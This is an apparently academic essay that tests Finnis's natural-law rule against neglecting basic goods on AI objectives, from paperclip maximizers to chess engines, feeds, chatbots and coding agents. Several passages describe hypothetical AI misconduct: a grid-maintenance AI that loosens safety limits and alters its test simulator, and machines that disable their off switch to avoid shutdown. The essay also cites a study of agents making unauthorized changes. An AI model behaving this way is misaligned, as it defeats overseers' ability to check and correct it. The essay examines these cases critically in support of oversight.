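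But Finnis cannot accept the formula itself. Suppose *a* is knowledge and *b* is friendship. The machine's split of 9.99 and 0.01 has more knowledge and less friendship than an even split. Since Finnis thinks the two goods have no common scale, he cannot call the machine's split worse overall. He accepts that one option is better than another if it has all the good of the other and more, so five units of each are better than four of knowledge and five of friendship. Neither the machine's split nor the even split is better than the other in this way.

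The gap between 3.22 and −2.30 depends on the formula giving the two goods equal weight. If welfare were 9 ln *a* + ln *b*, the machine's split would score slightly higher, 16.11 to 16.09. Few people would weight knowledge so heavily. But for Finnis, nothing about knowledge and friendship determines the correct weights, so a calculation cannot show that the machine's split is worse.

Under Finnis's rule, the fault must therefore lie in the machine's reasoning, which gave friendship no weight at all, and not in the total. Suppose instead that the staff of a remote research station agree to spend a winter on almost nothing but science. They know what they are giving up, have little taste for company, and set aside an hour a week for calls home. They might end up with the same split as the machine without breaking the rule.

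This is a weakness if we want the rule to explain harm. At a second station, a machine might impose the same routine on people who need company. They would be worse off than the volunteers, but the machine would break the rule even if they all happened to prefer solitude. Critics such as Koons and Shea can explain the harm more directly, because they think a great loss of one good can outweigh a slight gain in another.

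The difficulty mostly disappears for the paperclip maximizer. Paperclips are not a basic good, so if the machine kills everyone, every basic good is lost and nobody gains any. Leaving people alone is better in every respect that Finnis counts. He need not count the end of all pain as a gain, because in his postscript he denies that pain is an intelligible evil, although he calls it horrible. He can therefore say that the outcome is worse without adding up gains and losses. He cannot say this so easily about a machine that confines everyone indoors, because it prevents some deaths while destroying friendships.

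Finnis could also accept the first theorem about missing attributes, because its proof doesn't use the person's utility and shows only that the missing attributes fall to their minimum. He would have to allow that numbers can represent the amount of each good, but not that anyone can add the goods into a total. The second theorem depends on such a total, so he could accept the technical account of what happens to friendship but reject its measure of how bad the whole result is.

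### Finnis's case against maximizing

Finnis has a separate argument against maximizing. Utilitarians and other consequentialists hold that people should choose the act, or the rule for acting, that will produce the greatest net good. Finnis calls this instruction senseless rather than false, since "greatest net good" has meaning only if goods have a common measure.

The satisfaction of desire is one candidate for a common measure. Finnis agrees that someone can compare a desire for tea with a desire for coffee, but he doubts that anyone can compare either with the desire to be a good father or a true friend. He also doubts that pain and enjoyment lie on a single scale, as cold and heat do. Because of this problem, some consequentialists gave up on producing good and aimed only to cause the least evil.

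Finnis thinks the instruction to maximize good would be incomplete even if goods could be added. It doesn't specify whose good to maximize, and he says that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wavered for sixty years between his own happiness and everybody's. It also doesn't specify whether to distribute the good for the largest total, the highest average, the best result for the worst-off or equal shares for all. Finnis compares this to offering a prize for writing the most essays in the shortest time, which has no clear winner if one competitor hands in three essays tomorrow and another hands in twelve next week.

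His last objection is that there are countless possible alternatives, so an honest assessment of them would never end. In practice, he thinks, people make the calculation manageable by focusing on something they already want. They dwell on the good consequences of getting it and the bad consequences of failing, so the calculation comes out in favor of it. His examples include the forced collectivization of farms and the bombing of civilians to end a war.

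These objections have little force against a paperclip maximizer. "Maximize paperclips" is a clear instruction. Paperclips share a common unit, and it makes no difference to the goal who owns them. The machine's alternatives may be innumerable, but it has a definite test for comparing any two of them. If Finnis's only objection to maximizing were that the instruction makes no sense, he would have no objection to this machine.

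The objections are more useful against designers who claim that their machine maximizes the good. Suppose a health ministry builds a machine to maximize well-being and defines well-being as average life expectancy. The ministry has chosen part of one basic good, and it has put the average ahead of the prospects of the worst-off. It might then close a small hospital for people with a rare disease because the money would raise the average more elsewhere. Even correct arithmetic would not justify the ministry's choice of what to measure. Finnis finds the same mistake in human planners, who settle on a target first and then treat the calculation as proof that the target was right.

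### Fairness and detachment

Finnis's requirement of fairness between persons explains some wrongs that the rule against arbitrary preference does not. Suppose a company releases a machine that it thinks has a one in a hundred chance of destroying a city. The directors live in the city and value every basic good, but they will receive all the profit while their neighbours share only the danger. The obvious complaint is that the directors have treated their neighbours unfairly.

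Fairness is less helpful for explaining the harm a paperclip maximizer does, because the maximizer shows no favouritism. It would even pass a crude version of the Golden Rule, which asks whether you would accept the treatment you give to others, because it would turn itself into paperclips once it had used up everything else. Finnis avoids this result by insisting that impartiality among persons never permits indifference to the basic goods. Fairness then requires us to count everyone's friendships equally, but only because friendship is a basic good that we already have to take into account.

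A maximizer that resists being switched off lacks detachment, the ability to accept a project's failure. Finnis argues that even a failed attempt can be worthwhile, because a person who freely tries to do something sensible takes part in the good of self-determination. A paperclip maximizer's objective assigns no value to the attempt itself. An unfinished factory counts only for the paperclips it has made, so the machine has a reason to stop anyone from closing it.

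A machine could have this sort of detachment and still neglect the basic goods. Suppose it never interferes when its operators switch it off. If it dumps poison in the river, people may fall ill before anyone reaches the switch. Shutting it down limits the damage, but the machine has still given their health no weight.

### Intended deaths and side effects

Another of Finnis's requirements, respect for every basic good in every act, looks like the simplest explanation of what is wrong with killing people to make paperclips. In 1980 he applied it to acts that in themselves only or primarily damage a basic good. In the postscript he corrects this using a clearer account of intention. The corrected requirement is that people must not intend to destroy, damage or impede a basic good in anyone's life, either out of hatred or as a means to something supposedly better.

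On this account, a person intends everything they adopt as part of a plan, both the end and the means, but not the effects they merely foresee. Finnis rejects as a fiction the legal doctrine that people intend whatever they are certain will follow from their actions.

Suppose we treat the plan that a paperclip maximizer selects as its intention. If it covers all the farmland with factories and people starve, their deaths are a side effect, because the plan would work equally well if they found food somewhere else. If it takes people apart for the iron in their bodies, the damage to them is a means, because the plan cannot work without it. Killing the engineers to stop them from reaching the off switch would also be a means.

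The requirement covers damage to a basic good as well as its destruction, so it applies to the machine that dismantles people even if the machine intends only to collect iron and has no use for their deaths. Taking a living body apart is damage to life and health under any honest description, and Finnis warned in 1980 that people cannot describe their plans however they please.

The ban on intended harm therefore doesn't apply when the machine starves people as a side effect, even if it predicts every death, though it does apply when the machine dismantles them. This gap is serious because a machine that took all the farmland could cause human extinction without intending to harm anyone.

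Finnis's other requirements can rule out harmful side effects that the ban on intended harm allows. He writes that an act with a good effect and a bad one may satisfy that ban and still break the second, third, fourth or fifth requirement. The second is the rule against arbitrary preference, and it applies to the farmland as well as the dismantled bodies, since the machine gave human life no weight in either case.

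### A machine without power

Suppose a program on a laptop with no internet connection has the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, but can only turn a light on and off. The program hurts nobody, but its objective leaves out every basic good, so it breaks the rule as completely as the machine that destroys the Earth, as far as the rule applies to machines at all.

Lanier (2014) argues in *The Myth Of AI*, which opened the online discussion Russell contributed to, that the danger lies in what a system can physically do. He imagines cheap drones that fly around killing people. It makes no difference to the victims whether terrorists or an AI sent the drones, so he thinks society should worry about the drones and not the algorithm. This explains well why the laptop is harmless. It works less well for a machine that can plan, because it might find a way to get drones of its own.

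Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study how the danger grows with ability in machines with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. They prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable machine will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective, for example, might rearrange the whole world. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, as when a robot with an untrained control system just falls over.

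Their more realistic example is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards it for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading exceeds a set limit, so the AI raises the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The grid now has fewer small outages but a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent AI would probably not have got its changes accepted.

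The main theorem in Marklund and colleagues makes the unrealistic assumption that learning how good one outcome is gives no information about how good any other is. They also prove a version in which the machine can generalize within a group of similar outcomes but not from one group to another. Neither version shows that every capable machine will be dangerous.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that their robot is powerful enough to keep changing the world until its score is as high as possible. A real machine might try to acquire that much power because more resources would help with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

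Suppose a paperclip maximizer takes over a country's farmland and the people starve. Instrumental convergence explains why it took the land. The omitted-variable theorem explains why it left no fields for growing food, since any field it spared could have held another factory. Finnis's rule explains why the people's need for food was a reason to spare the fields, whatever the machine's objective was.

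## Would an objective that lists every basic good satisfy the rule?

An objective with a term for every basic good would correct the paperclip maximizer's most obvious fault, but it could still leave people with none of one good, depending on how the formula combines its terms. Finnis also objects to any formula meant to measure the goods against each other.

### Four formulas for ten units

Suppose the town with ten units of resources has its machine score both knowledge, *a*, and friendship, *b*, and either can now fall to zero. Four formulas that include both goods divide the units in four different ways:

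| What the machine maximizes | Knowledge | Friendship |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51*a* + 0.49*b* | 10 | 0 |
| 0.51 ln *a* + 0.49 ln *b* | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| The smaller of *a* and *b* | 5 | 5 |
| *a*, with at least 2 units of each | 8 | 2 |

With the weighted sum, moving a unit of resources from friendship to knowledge loses 0.49 and gains 0.51, so the machine moves all ten. It does count friendship, because if a unit produced twice as much friendship as knowledge, the machine would put all ten into friendship instead. But that would leave the town with no knowledge. The formula passes the first question of the test, whether each good counts as a reason, but fails the fourth, whether the plan makes reasonable allowance for the other goods.

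Logarithms prevent this, because each additional unit of a good adds more to the score when the good is scarce. But they can give too much weight to a good that has almost disappeared. Raising friendship from 0.001 to 0.01 adds as much to the score as multiplying the town's knowledge by ten. Maximizing the score could therefore mean closing most of the town's schools for a tiny gain in friendship, a trade few people would make.

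Maximizing the smaller amount requires a common unit, even though it appears to use no weights. If the town starts measuring friendship in units half the size, the same friendship gets twice the number, and the machine divides the resources 6.67 to 3.33, with friendship getting the smaller share. The weighted sum is even more sensitive, since under the new units it would give all ten to friendship. The logarithmic formula gives the same split as before, because doubling *b* only adds a constant to the score.

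The minimum threshold doesn't require a common unit, since the town can set each minimum in that good's own units. The resulting machine is a specialist with limits, rather like Anna, who lives for history but writes to one old friend. But after posting her letter, Anna still has a reason to leave the archive for a sick colleague. Once the town has two units of friendship, the machine leaves any more out of account, so it would cut friendship from six units to two for the slightest gain in knowledge. Maximizing the smaller amount has a similar gap, because whichever good is ahead gets no weight until the other catches up.

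So only the logarithmic formula always gives both goods some weight and also leaves the town with some of each. The amount of each depends on the weights. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, friendship would get only a tenth of a unit.

### Training machines on several objectives

Computer scientists have studied formulas like these for reasons unrelated to Finnis. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) point out that ethical, legal and safety frameworks all require balancing several conflicting factors. They argue that maximizing a single expected total handles these conflicts badly. They would keep a separate score for each objective and combine the scores non-linearly, as every formula in the table except the first does.

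*A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* describes one way to do this, which is to reach a minimum on one objective and then maximize another (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2023), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, instead start from loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Their most successful function scores gains logarithmically and losses exponentially. In a simple version, a gain of 3 scores ln 4, or about 1.4, while a loss of 3 scores 1 − *e*³, or about −19. A machine using this function will rarely accept a large loss on one objective for a large gain on another. In small simulated environments, it learned faster than the leading method they compared it with.

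A machine that strictly maximizes the smaller amount chooses two units of each good over 1.99 of one and 8 of the other. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) defines softer versions of such objectives, with a setting that controls how sharply they favour one extreme. A soft minimum is a compromise between the average and the minimum. With a fairly gentle setting, it scores the first option 2 and the second about 4.1, so the machine gives up a hundredth of a unit of one good to gain six units of the other, as most people would.

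These methods also appear in research on language models. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes an "alignment tax", in which training a model to be safer makes it worse at reasoning or less helpful, because the training treats these aims as competing terms in a single sum. The paper recommends giving each aim its own reward and looking for the Pareto set, the options for which any gain on one aim requires a loss on another.

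The Pareto set appeals to a follower of Finnis, who accepts that an option is better if it has all the good of another and more. But the set rules out very little. It includes every way of using all ten of the town's units, even ten for knowledge and none for friendship. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of someone who could either prevent the Holocaust or have a piece of cake. Both options are in the Pareto set, because preventing the Holocaust provides no cake.

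### What a complete list could miss

Adding goods to the objective helps only if the list is complete, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, thinks a small omission could be disastrous. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, our wish not to do the same thing over and over. It might find one highly optimized experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind he imagines knows which feelings people enjoy but not that the feelings should be about something real. It might give people the thrill of scientific discovery without any discoveries.

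Finnis's list would cover the second omission, because knowledge is a basic good and a false feeling of discovery isn't knowledge. The first is harder to cover, because boredom is not on any of the lists, and a machine could score very well on friendship by repeating one enjoyable evening between two friends forever. Finnis would say this misunderstands friendship, because people never finish taking part in it. But a formula that contains only the word "friendship" and a way of counting it doesn't include that understanding.

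Yudkowsky assumes a machine powerful enough to push its score to an extreme, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do in their theorem about omitted variables. A weaker system whose objective left out boredom might just recommend the same restaurant too often.

Even a listed good may lose its meaning when someone measures it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) traces how a social media user's desire for meaningful connection turns into engagement figures, then daily active users for the company, then quarterly revenue for its investors. If the town's machine measured friendship by messages sent, it could raise *b* by starting arguments.

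The designers would also have to choose a list, and philosophers disagree about whether items such as marriage and pleasure belong on it. If a whole country were run on a single objective function, a mistake in the list would affect everyone who lived there.

Grisez and colleagues give a deeper reason to doubt such an objective. They hold that integral human fulfilment is an ideal, not a very large goal, and a machine that maximized a weighted total of all the goods would treat it as a goal. The machine might also sacrifice one person's health to improve the health of ten others, so it could break Finnis's requirements about persons even if it neglected no good.

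### Where the weights come from

Finnis bases his main objection on the rule itself. He thinks the rule requires people to recognize that each basic good is equally basic, so none can serve as a measure of the others, and that any calculation "that pretends to commensurate them is irrational". By this standard, designers who choose weights of 0.51 and 0.49 are already making a mistake if they think they have discovered how much knowledge and friendship are worth.

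*The Specification Trap* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. Anyone who tries to build a utility function out of them must choose weights arbitrarily, switch between inconsistent orderings, or leave some values out while claiming to include everything. If Berlin is right, better data will not help, because there are no correct weights to find.

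Engineers might reply that a machine could learn the weights from the trade-offs people make every day. The usual method is to show someone many pairs of options and fit a model that predicts which they will pick. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) questions this method because one person's judgments may come from several core values that conflict irreducibly. Wang gives the example of a traveller who chooses a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, over one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. He may have simply preferred Lisbon, had no preference and picked it at random, or come to prefer it after thinking harder. The data look identical in all three cases, but only in the first does his choice reveal how he values money and architecture.

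Edelman and colleagues make a related complaint, that a ranking of preferences records what people choose but not why. Whether someone breaks Finnis's rule depends on their reasons. Anna and Paul both skip dinner to stay in the archive, and only Paul breaks the rule, but a machine trained on their diaries would learn the same low weight for friendship from each.

Finnis accepts that a cost-benefit analysis may have a definite best solution once someone has decided to become a scholar, or a society has decided to go to war. The scholar can work out whether a month in Rome is worth the fare, though she could not have used such a calculation to decide whether to become a scholar. Weights are therefore acceptable when they record a commitment that someone has made for good reasons, but they mislead people who take them for a measurement of value.

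Two of Wang's examples show the difference. The software that steers a self-driving car adds up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers adjust the weights until the car performs well in tests, and no one claims that the numbers express a defensible view about how to distribute risk. In the other example, researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers in the United States. Sending livers further gives very sick patients in every region a fairer chance, but it takes longer and can damage the organs. The researchers recorded deaths, regional inequality and travel distance separately, eliminated any rule that was worse than another in some respect and better in none, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. After the policymakers choose, a computer can rank patients by a single number, such as medical urgency minus a penalty for distance.

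The liver case is close to what Finnis allows. People responsible for the patients make the commitment and can see what they are giving up. The car's weights may be just as sensible, but nobody seems to have asked whether they make reasonable allowance for everything they affect.

This solution works less well as a machine affects more people. Anna could reasonably give a personal assistant program weights that favour history, because it would plan only her time. A hospital or a city can make commitments through its own procedures. But no person or institution has made commitments on behalf of all humanity, so the weights for a superintelligence would impose somebody's personal priorities on everyone else. Finnis also thinks priorities must stay open to revision. If Anna's spouse fell ill, she would need to be able to change her assistant's weights right away.

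### Machines that recognize a hard choice

Designers could build machines that notice when they have reached a conflict, rather than try to settle every conflict in advance. In *Apples and oranges* (2025), the legal scholar Allan McCay argues that AI may be poor at choosing between very different kinds of value, such as justice and efficiency in legal work. He thinks this could slow the automation of such work without stopping it. He says a machine that excelled at everything else but could not resolve these conflicts rationally would be a "superishintelligence" rather than a superintelligence. He proposes a sort of Turing test for how machines handle such conflicts, and in 2026 he asked other researchers for ideas for *an incommensurability benchmark*.

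Such a test would be difficult to mark, because if two options have no common measure, there may be no correct answer to compare with the machine's. An examiner could still mark the reasoning and fail a machine that ignored one of the goods.

In *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter of the collection *AI Morality*, Chang proposes designing machines to recognize hard choices, which she defines as choices between options that are on a par. She distinguishes these from cases of uncertainty, vagueness and incomparability. She thinks rational choice doesn't apply to options that cannot be compared, and a machine may as well flip a coin between them. In a hard choice, the fact that the options are on a par never makes a coin flip permissible.

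Finnis thinks the options in most serious choices cannot be ranked by value, but he would deny that this makes the choice arbitrary. He calls the adoption of commitments "far from being blind, arbitrary, directionless, or indiscriminate". On his view, a student choosing between history and medicine shouldn't flip a coin just because no scale can rank the two.

In practice, Chang's proposal would suit Finnis quite well, because people make the commitments and the machine carries them out. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes her project to build it, which began as a one-year study with simplified "toy" models. Recruitment software, for instance, would refer a hard choice between two differently qualified candidates to the hiring committee. The committee would clarify which values mattered most, and its answer would shape the software's later decisions. The team was also prototyping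 an app that identifies hard choices in a user's life and asks what commitments might resolve them.

Wang suggests a way for a machine to detect these choices. It would use several scoring formulas with slightly different weights, each representing a permissible way of balancing the objectives, and would act only when all of them ranked the same option first. Suppose the town's machine uses two logarithmic formulas, one with weights of 0.6 for knowledge and 0.4 for friendship and the other with the reverse. One option offers eight units of knowledge and two of friendship, and the other offers two of knowledge and eight of friendship. The formulas rank different options first, so the machine reports a hard choice. Adding a tenth of a unit of knowledge to the first option doesn't change this. But both formulas score an even split higher than 9.9 units of knowledge and 0.1 of friendship, so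 the machine can reject the lopsided option by itself.

Permitting a range of weights fits Finnis's rule better than fixing a single set, because it can rule out some priorities as unreasonable without treating any one as correct. Its weakness is that somebody must decide which weights to permit. Finnis gives a reason to exclude a weight of zero, but none to set the limit at 0.4 rather than 0.3.

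Referring choices to people also takes time. Wang notes that a car would be dangerous if it handed every hard choice to its driver. He doubts that machines can resolve hard choices for themselves, since that would require them to revise their own objectives, and he thinks it is unclear whether we should want them to. For Finnis, making a commitment is a free choice, so a machine that only followed its scores could not make one.

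### Written principles and judgment

Companies also guide language models with principles in ordinary language. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules. It lists, in no particular order, many considerations for Claude to weigh when a request might cause harm, including education, creative expression, privacy and fairness. It also sets a few hard constraints that Claude must not weigh against other considerations, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties.

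This structure is closer to Finnis's requirements than a weighted sum is. He too excludes some acts before any balancing and leaves much of the rest to good judgment. In a written principle, one can also explain that friendship matters for its own sake, which is impossible with a coefficient of 0.49. But the constitution is not a list of basic goods, and Anthropic did not write it to satisfy his rule.

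Wang argues that such methods only move the calculation to an earlier stage. During training, a reward model gives each possible answer a single score, so the trade-offs among principles are still reduced to a number. This is a fair point about ranking, because any two scores are either equal or unequal, which leaves no room for hard choices. It is less convincing as an objection to the judgment behind the score. A teacher may consider an essay's originality and accuracy without measuring either against the other, and then give it 14 out of 20. The mark records her judgment, but it doesn't show that she added anything up.

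Edelman and colleagues object that written principles don't specify what a value is or how one value supports another, so a model must guess. They say one result is that automated moderators ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. They prefer a more structured representation of values, which could help an assistant asked about health work out that the user wants, say, vitality and joy rather than just the longest possible life. They admit this approach is still mostly theoretical.

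The origin of the principles matters too. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) built a constitution partly from the reasons people gave for preferring one AI response to another. In one example, a user wrote the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and the annotator preferred the longer of two polite replies because the shorter one sounded dismissive. Without that explanation, the choice could have been mistaken for a preference for more detail. People who compared this constitution with one based on preferences alone found it more coherent, more pluralistic and better grounded morally, though the choice of constitution made little difference to the trained models' benchmark scores.

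Bell and colleagues also warn that comments on ordinary conversations rarely mention dangers that seldom arise or things the model already does well. A constitution could likewise omit a basic good because nobody had cause to complain about it. The researchers therefore add principles from people's general statements about what AI should value. Asking people what matters to them, as well as which answer they liked, is a practical way for designers to find goods they have forgotten.

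### A moral machine may not be a safe one

Even a machine that weighed every basic good with excellent judgment might not be safe. D'Alessandro argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that a machine can follow respectable moral rules and still be dangerous. He calls an AI safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger people, and morally aligned if its behaviour follows plausible moral rules that it can apply to almost any action. An abusive chatbot may be safe without being morally aligned if only a few thick-skinned researchers can talk to it. A machine that obeys a moral theory on which good results justify any means might sacrifice many human test subjects.

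His main target is deontology, the family of moral theories based on duties and prohibitions. He argues that advanced AI systems following standard versions of it need not be especially safe, although people often expect them to be safer because deontology forbids many kinds of harm. Finnis's ethics also contains strict prohibitions, so the same question arises for a machine that followed its requirements.

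An objective that lists every basic good would be safer in one respect. D'Alessandro discusses Bernard Williams's story of wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. A machine that started from Finnis's goods could not reach that conclusion, because those goods are human and Finnis forbids intentionally destroying human life for the sake of something supposedly better.

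But the machine might still do great damage by making a mistake. Suppose it runs a country's communications and decides that people have neglected friendship and religion for years. It shuts down most of the internet to give them room for both. When the government tries to switch it off, the machine disables the switch because it expects its replacement to neglect those goods. The machine has weighed every basic good, but it may have misjudged what people need, or been right about that and wrong to take the decision away from them.

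D'Alessandro thinks safety should come first when the risk of catastrophe is great enough. One of his reasons is that morality may not be the only thing that matters, so we could have good non-moral reasons to stop a machine from doing what morality requires. Finnis could not accept this, since he thinks moral requirements are what full practical reasonableness demands. He could more easily accept another of D'Alessandro's reasons, which is that nobody can be nearly certain that a machine has the right principles, that its training worked and that it will apply the principles correctly, while extinction and some other harms cannot be undone.

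Similarly, Anthropic's constitution generally puts not undermining human oversight of AI ahead of Claude's other ethical values, because training is imperfect and could have given Claude mistaken values without anyone noticing. This priority resembles the one Finnis gives to life as a precondition of the other goods, since people who can still switch a machine off can correct its mistakes about those goods. Giving oversight priority doesn't imply that it is worth more than friendship or knowledge.

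## Do ordinary task-specialized AI systems violate the rule?

A chess engine picks the move with the highest score, and the score depends only on who is likely to win. Its objective gives no weight to health, friendship or almost anything else that people value, and the paperclip maximizer has the same fault. Yet few people would call a chess engine unreasonable. A program that predicts the shape a protein will fold into is just as narrow, and biologists find it useful.

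Finnis's permission to specialize explains part of the difference. Anna may devote her life to history as long as she doesn't deny that friendship is good. A chess engine has no plan of life and doesn't deny the value of any basic good, but neither does a paperclip maximizer. The engine is harmless because it only recommends moves to people who also care about other things. So whether a narrow system is acceptable depends mostly on the people around it and on what it can affect.

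### Tools and the technical order

Finnis distinguishes four kinds of order in human affairs and illustrates them with a lecture. The movement of sound from the lecturer's vocal cords to the listeners' ears belongs to the order that natural science studies. The lecturer's arguments have a logical order. The English language and the teaching technique belong to the technical order, which people impose on whatever material is in their power, as in cooking or shipbuilding. The lecturer's decision to spend part of their life teaching belongs to the moral order, which people bring into their own actions by deliberating and choosing.

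A chess engine belongs to the technical order, so we can judge it by whether it finds strong moves quickly. Finnis's nine requirements belong to the moral order, so they apply to the people who build, sell and use the engine. The engine itself cannot neglect friendship, any more than a bread knife can. Finnis warns against explaining one order entirely by methods that suit another. In his postscript, he worries that even his own phrase "plan of life" could lead to this mistake, because "plan" comes mainly from the technical order.

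But using a tool is a choice, so the same activity can belong to both orders, as Finnis thinks legal reasoning does. In *Natural Law and Legal Reasoning* (1990), he argues that judges face countless questions that reason alone cannot settle, so they should follow authoritative legal sources where these are clear and respect a few absolute moral rights and duties. A judge can apply a statute much as an engineer applies a standard, but only within those moral limits. Finnis also warns that no human right is safe if people take cost-benefit reasoning outside its "appropriate technical sphere" and let it govern how they treat the basic goods.

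Calling a system a tool therefore doesn't acquit the people who release it.

### Which side effects people may ignore

Finnis allows people to disregard some, and often all, of the side effects of every choice. People who commit themselves to scholarship fail to save the lives they could have saved as doctors. They also produce fewer material goods, have less time for politics or art, and leave other subjects unexplored when they research one. Similarly, someone who writes a chess engine could have written software for ambulances instead.

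This permission is consistent with the rule, which forbids ignoring any basic good, because ignoring a particular effect on a good is different from ignoring the good itself. The programmer can believe that health matters without counting the patients she might have helped. She would break the rule if she gave health no weight when her own program put somebody's health at risk.

All of Finnis's examples here are opportunities that people give up, and none involves injuring anyone. A few pages later he demands that people minimize harmful side effects and avoid irreparable harm, but he doesn't explain how the two passages fit together. The most natural reading is that people may ignore many of the benefits their projects fail to provide, but have much less freedom to ignore the injuries they cause.

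Developers still need to know how far to trace a system's effects. Finnis observes that legal decisions about what someone should reasonably have foreseen depend almost entirely on social commitments and moral judgments, not on a calculation of consequences. By that standard, the developer of a chess engine needn't trace its effects through the whole economy. The developer of hospital software has to think about patients, because caring for them is the hospital's purpose.

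### When a narrow objective is acceptable

Finnis does not discuss AI systems in these passages, but his reasons for allowing specialization and limiting side effects suggest four questions to ask about one:

1. Who chose the narrow objective, and why?
2. Does someone else look after the goods it leaves out?
3. How much can the system affect?
4. Can people stop it and repair any harm?

A priority is unreasonable if it rests on a low opinion of the other goods, so the reasons for choosing an objective matter. Suppose a man writes a chess engine because he thinks nothing but chess is worth doing. He breaks the rule, even though his engine is harmless and other people can use it reasonably.

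Specialists can usually rely on other people. A surgeon can concentrate on a patient's knee because an anaesthetist monitors the patient's breathing and a family member will drive the patient home. This works only if the others have the time, information and authority to do their part. The more an AI system can affect, the more other people have to look after. They also need to be able to stop the system, because Finnis expects priorities to stay open to revision and because some harm is irreparable.

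These questions don't produce a score. A chess engine can do so little that nobody needs to supervise it, but a system that controls a city's water needs supervision even if its designers had excellent reasons for its objective.

### Five systems

The chess engine clearly doesn't violate the rule. The best case against it concerns play, which is itself a basic good. Finnis says that what players have in common is a "good play of the game". A player who secretly consults an engine wins but spoils the game for the opponent. Honest players may suffer too, if they spend their evenings memorizing the engine's moves and stop enjoying their own games. These are real losses, but they come from how people use the engine, and players and tournament organizers can reduce them. The protein predictor raises a more serious worry, since someone might use it to help design a poison. Its makers should consider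 who has access to it, but a predicted shape causes harm only if a person acts on it.

Suppose a program schedules a hospital's operations to keep the operating rooms empty for as little time as possible. The hospital has a good reason for this objective, because it can treat more patients when the rooms are in use. Doctors and nurses look after the patients, and a manager can overrule the program. The strongest objection is that the manager may never see the problem. If long, unpredictable operations tend to leave gaps, the program will keep putting them at the end of the day, when the hospital cancels whatever it has no time for. Each day's list looks sensible, but the same patients keep going home untreated, and the people responsible for their care lack the information to notice. The program is acceptable if somebody regularly checks who is waiting and how dangerous the delay is. The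 staff also need a way to run the operating rooms without the program, or they cannot safely switch it off.

An engagement-ranking feed orders posts by how likely they are to keep people looking or reacting. In its defence, the company needs an income, newspaper editors also choose headlines that people will read, and users can close the app at any time and see friends, sleep or read a book instead. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, nevertheless name recommenders that radicalize their users as one of the harms they want to prevent.

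Even without radicalization, the case against the feed is strong. An extra hour of scrolling often replaces sleep or time with other people. The company relies on users to protect these goods, while its system learns what makes it hard for them to stop. Anna can neglect dinner parties because she knows her own tastes, but the company can't use that reason to justify setting the priorities of millions of strangers. If it has never asked what the extra hours replace, it has not made reasonable allowance for the other goods, whatever researchers eventually find about the harm. A feed that ranks only by engagement therefore violates the rule, unless the company investigates what people are giving up and changes the ranking when it finds a problem.

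The companion chatbot is harder to judge because it seems to offer friendship, one of the basic goods. Finnis follows Aristotle in separating full friendship from relationships formed for usefulness or fun. Full friends act at least partly for each other's sake, and each wants the other's good as part of their own. A chatbot can be useful and amusing, but it can't be a friend in this sense unless it has a good of its own that the user could care about. Still, a widower who talks to one when everyone he knows is asleep isn't giving up a friend. Finnis wonders whether some of his readers, or he, may have no friends in the full sense.

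Now suppose the chatbot's makers train it only to keep conversations going. If the widower stops ringing his sister because the chatbot is easier company, its score goes up. The makers can hardly say that his family will meet his need for friendship when their product competes with his family. This is the strongest argument that the chatbot violates the rule, and it succeeds against makers who measure only time spent talking. It is much weaker against makers who want the widower to be less lonely and would count a call to his sister as a success.

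A coding agent may have a narrow task, such as making one failing test pass, and broad permissions to carry it out. Its user chose the task for a good reason and can read the changes afterwards. If the code gets worse, she can restore the old version, but she cannot undo everything the agent might do. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) identifies actions that change outside systems and that an agent cannot freely and instantly reverse by itself, including payments, emails, database writes and code releases.

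An agent can finish its task and still make changes its user didn't authorize. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares each change an agent makes with the changes its user authorized, and reports unauthorized changes in 12.8% of otherwise successful runs with email, calendar and ticket tools. Automatic safeguards can help. In *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers examined 300 runs of a coding agent with fifteen learned guardrails and counted 129 safety gains and 32 adverse effects. But the user's simplest precaution is to narrow the agent's permissions. For example, the agent's narrow objective is fine if it works on a copy of the customer records, but a user who gives it the originals is risking other people's records to save herself ten minutes.

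### A technical counterpart of reasonable allowance

Designers can also try to build some allowance for other goods into the system's objective. They cannot list everything the system should leave alone, so Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty that needs no such list. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes a system for changing its own ability to reach other goals. An action *a* in situation *s* scores:

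R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)| ÷ ΣQᵢ(*s*, ∅)

R is the ordinary reward for the task. Qᵢ measures how well the system could do at another goal, *i*, if it took the action and then pursued that goal as well as possible. ∅ stands for doing nothing, and the sums run over all the other goals. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

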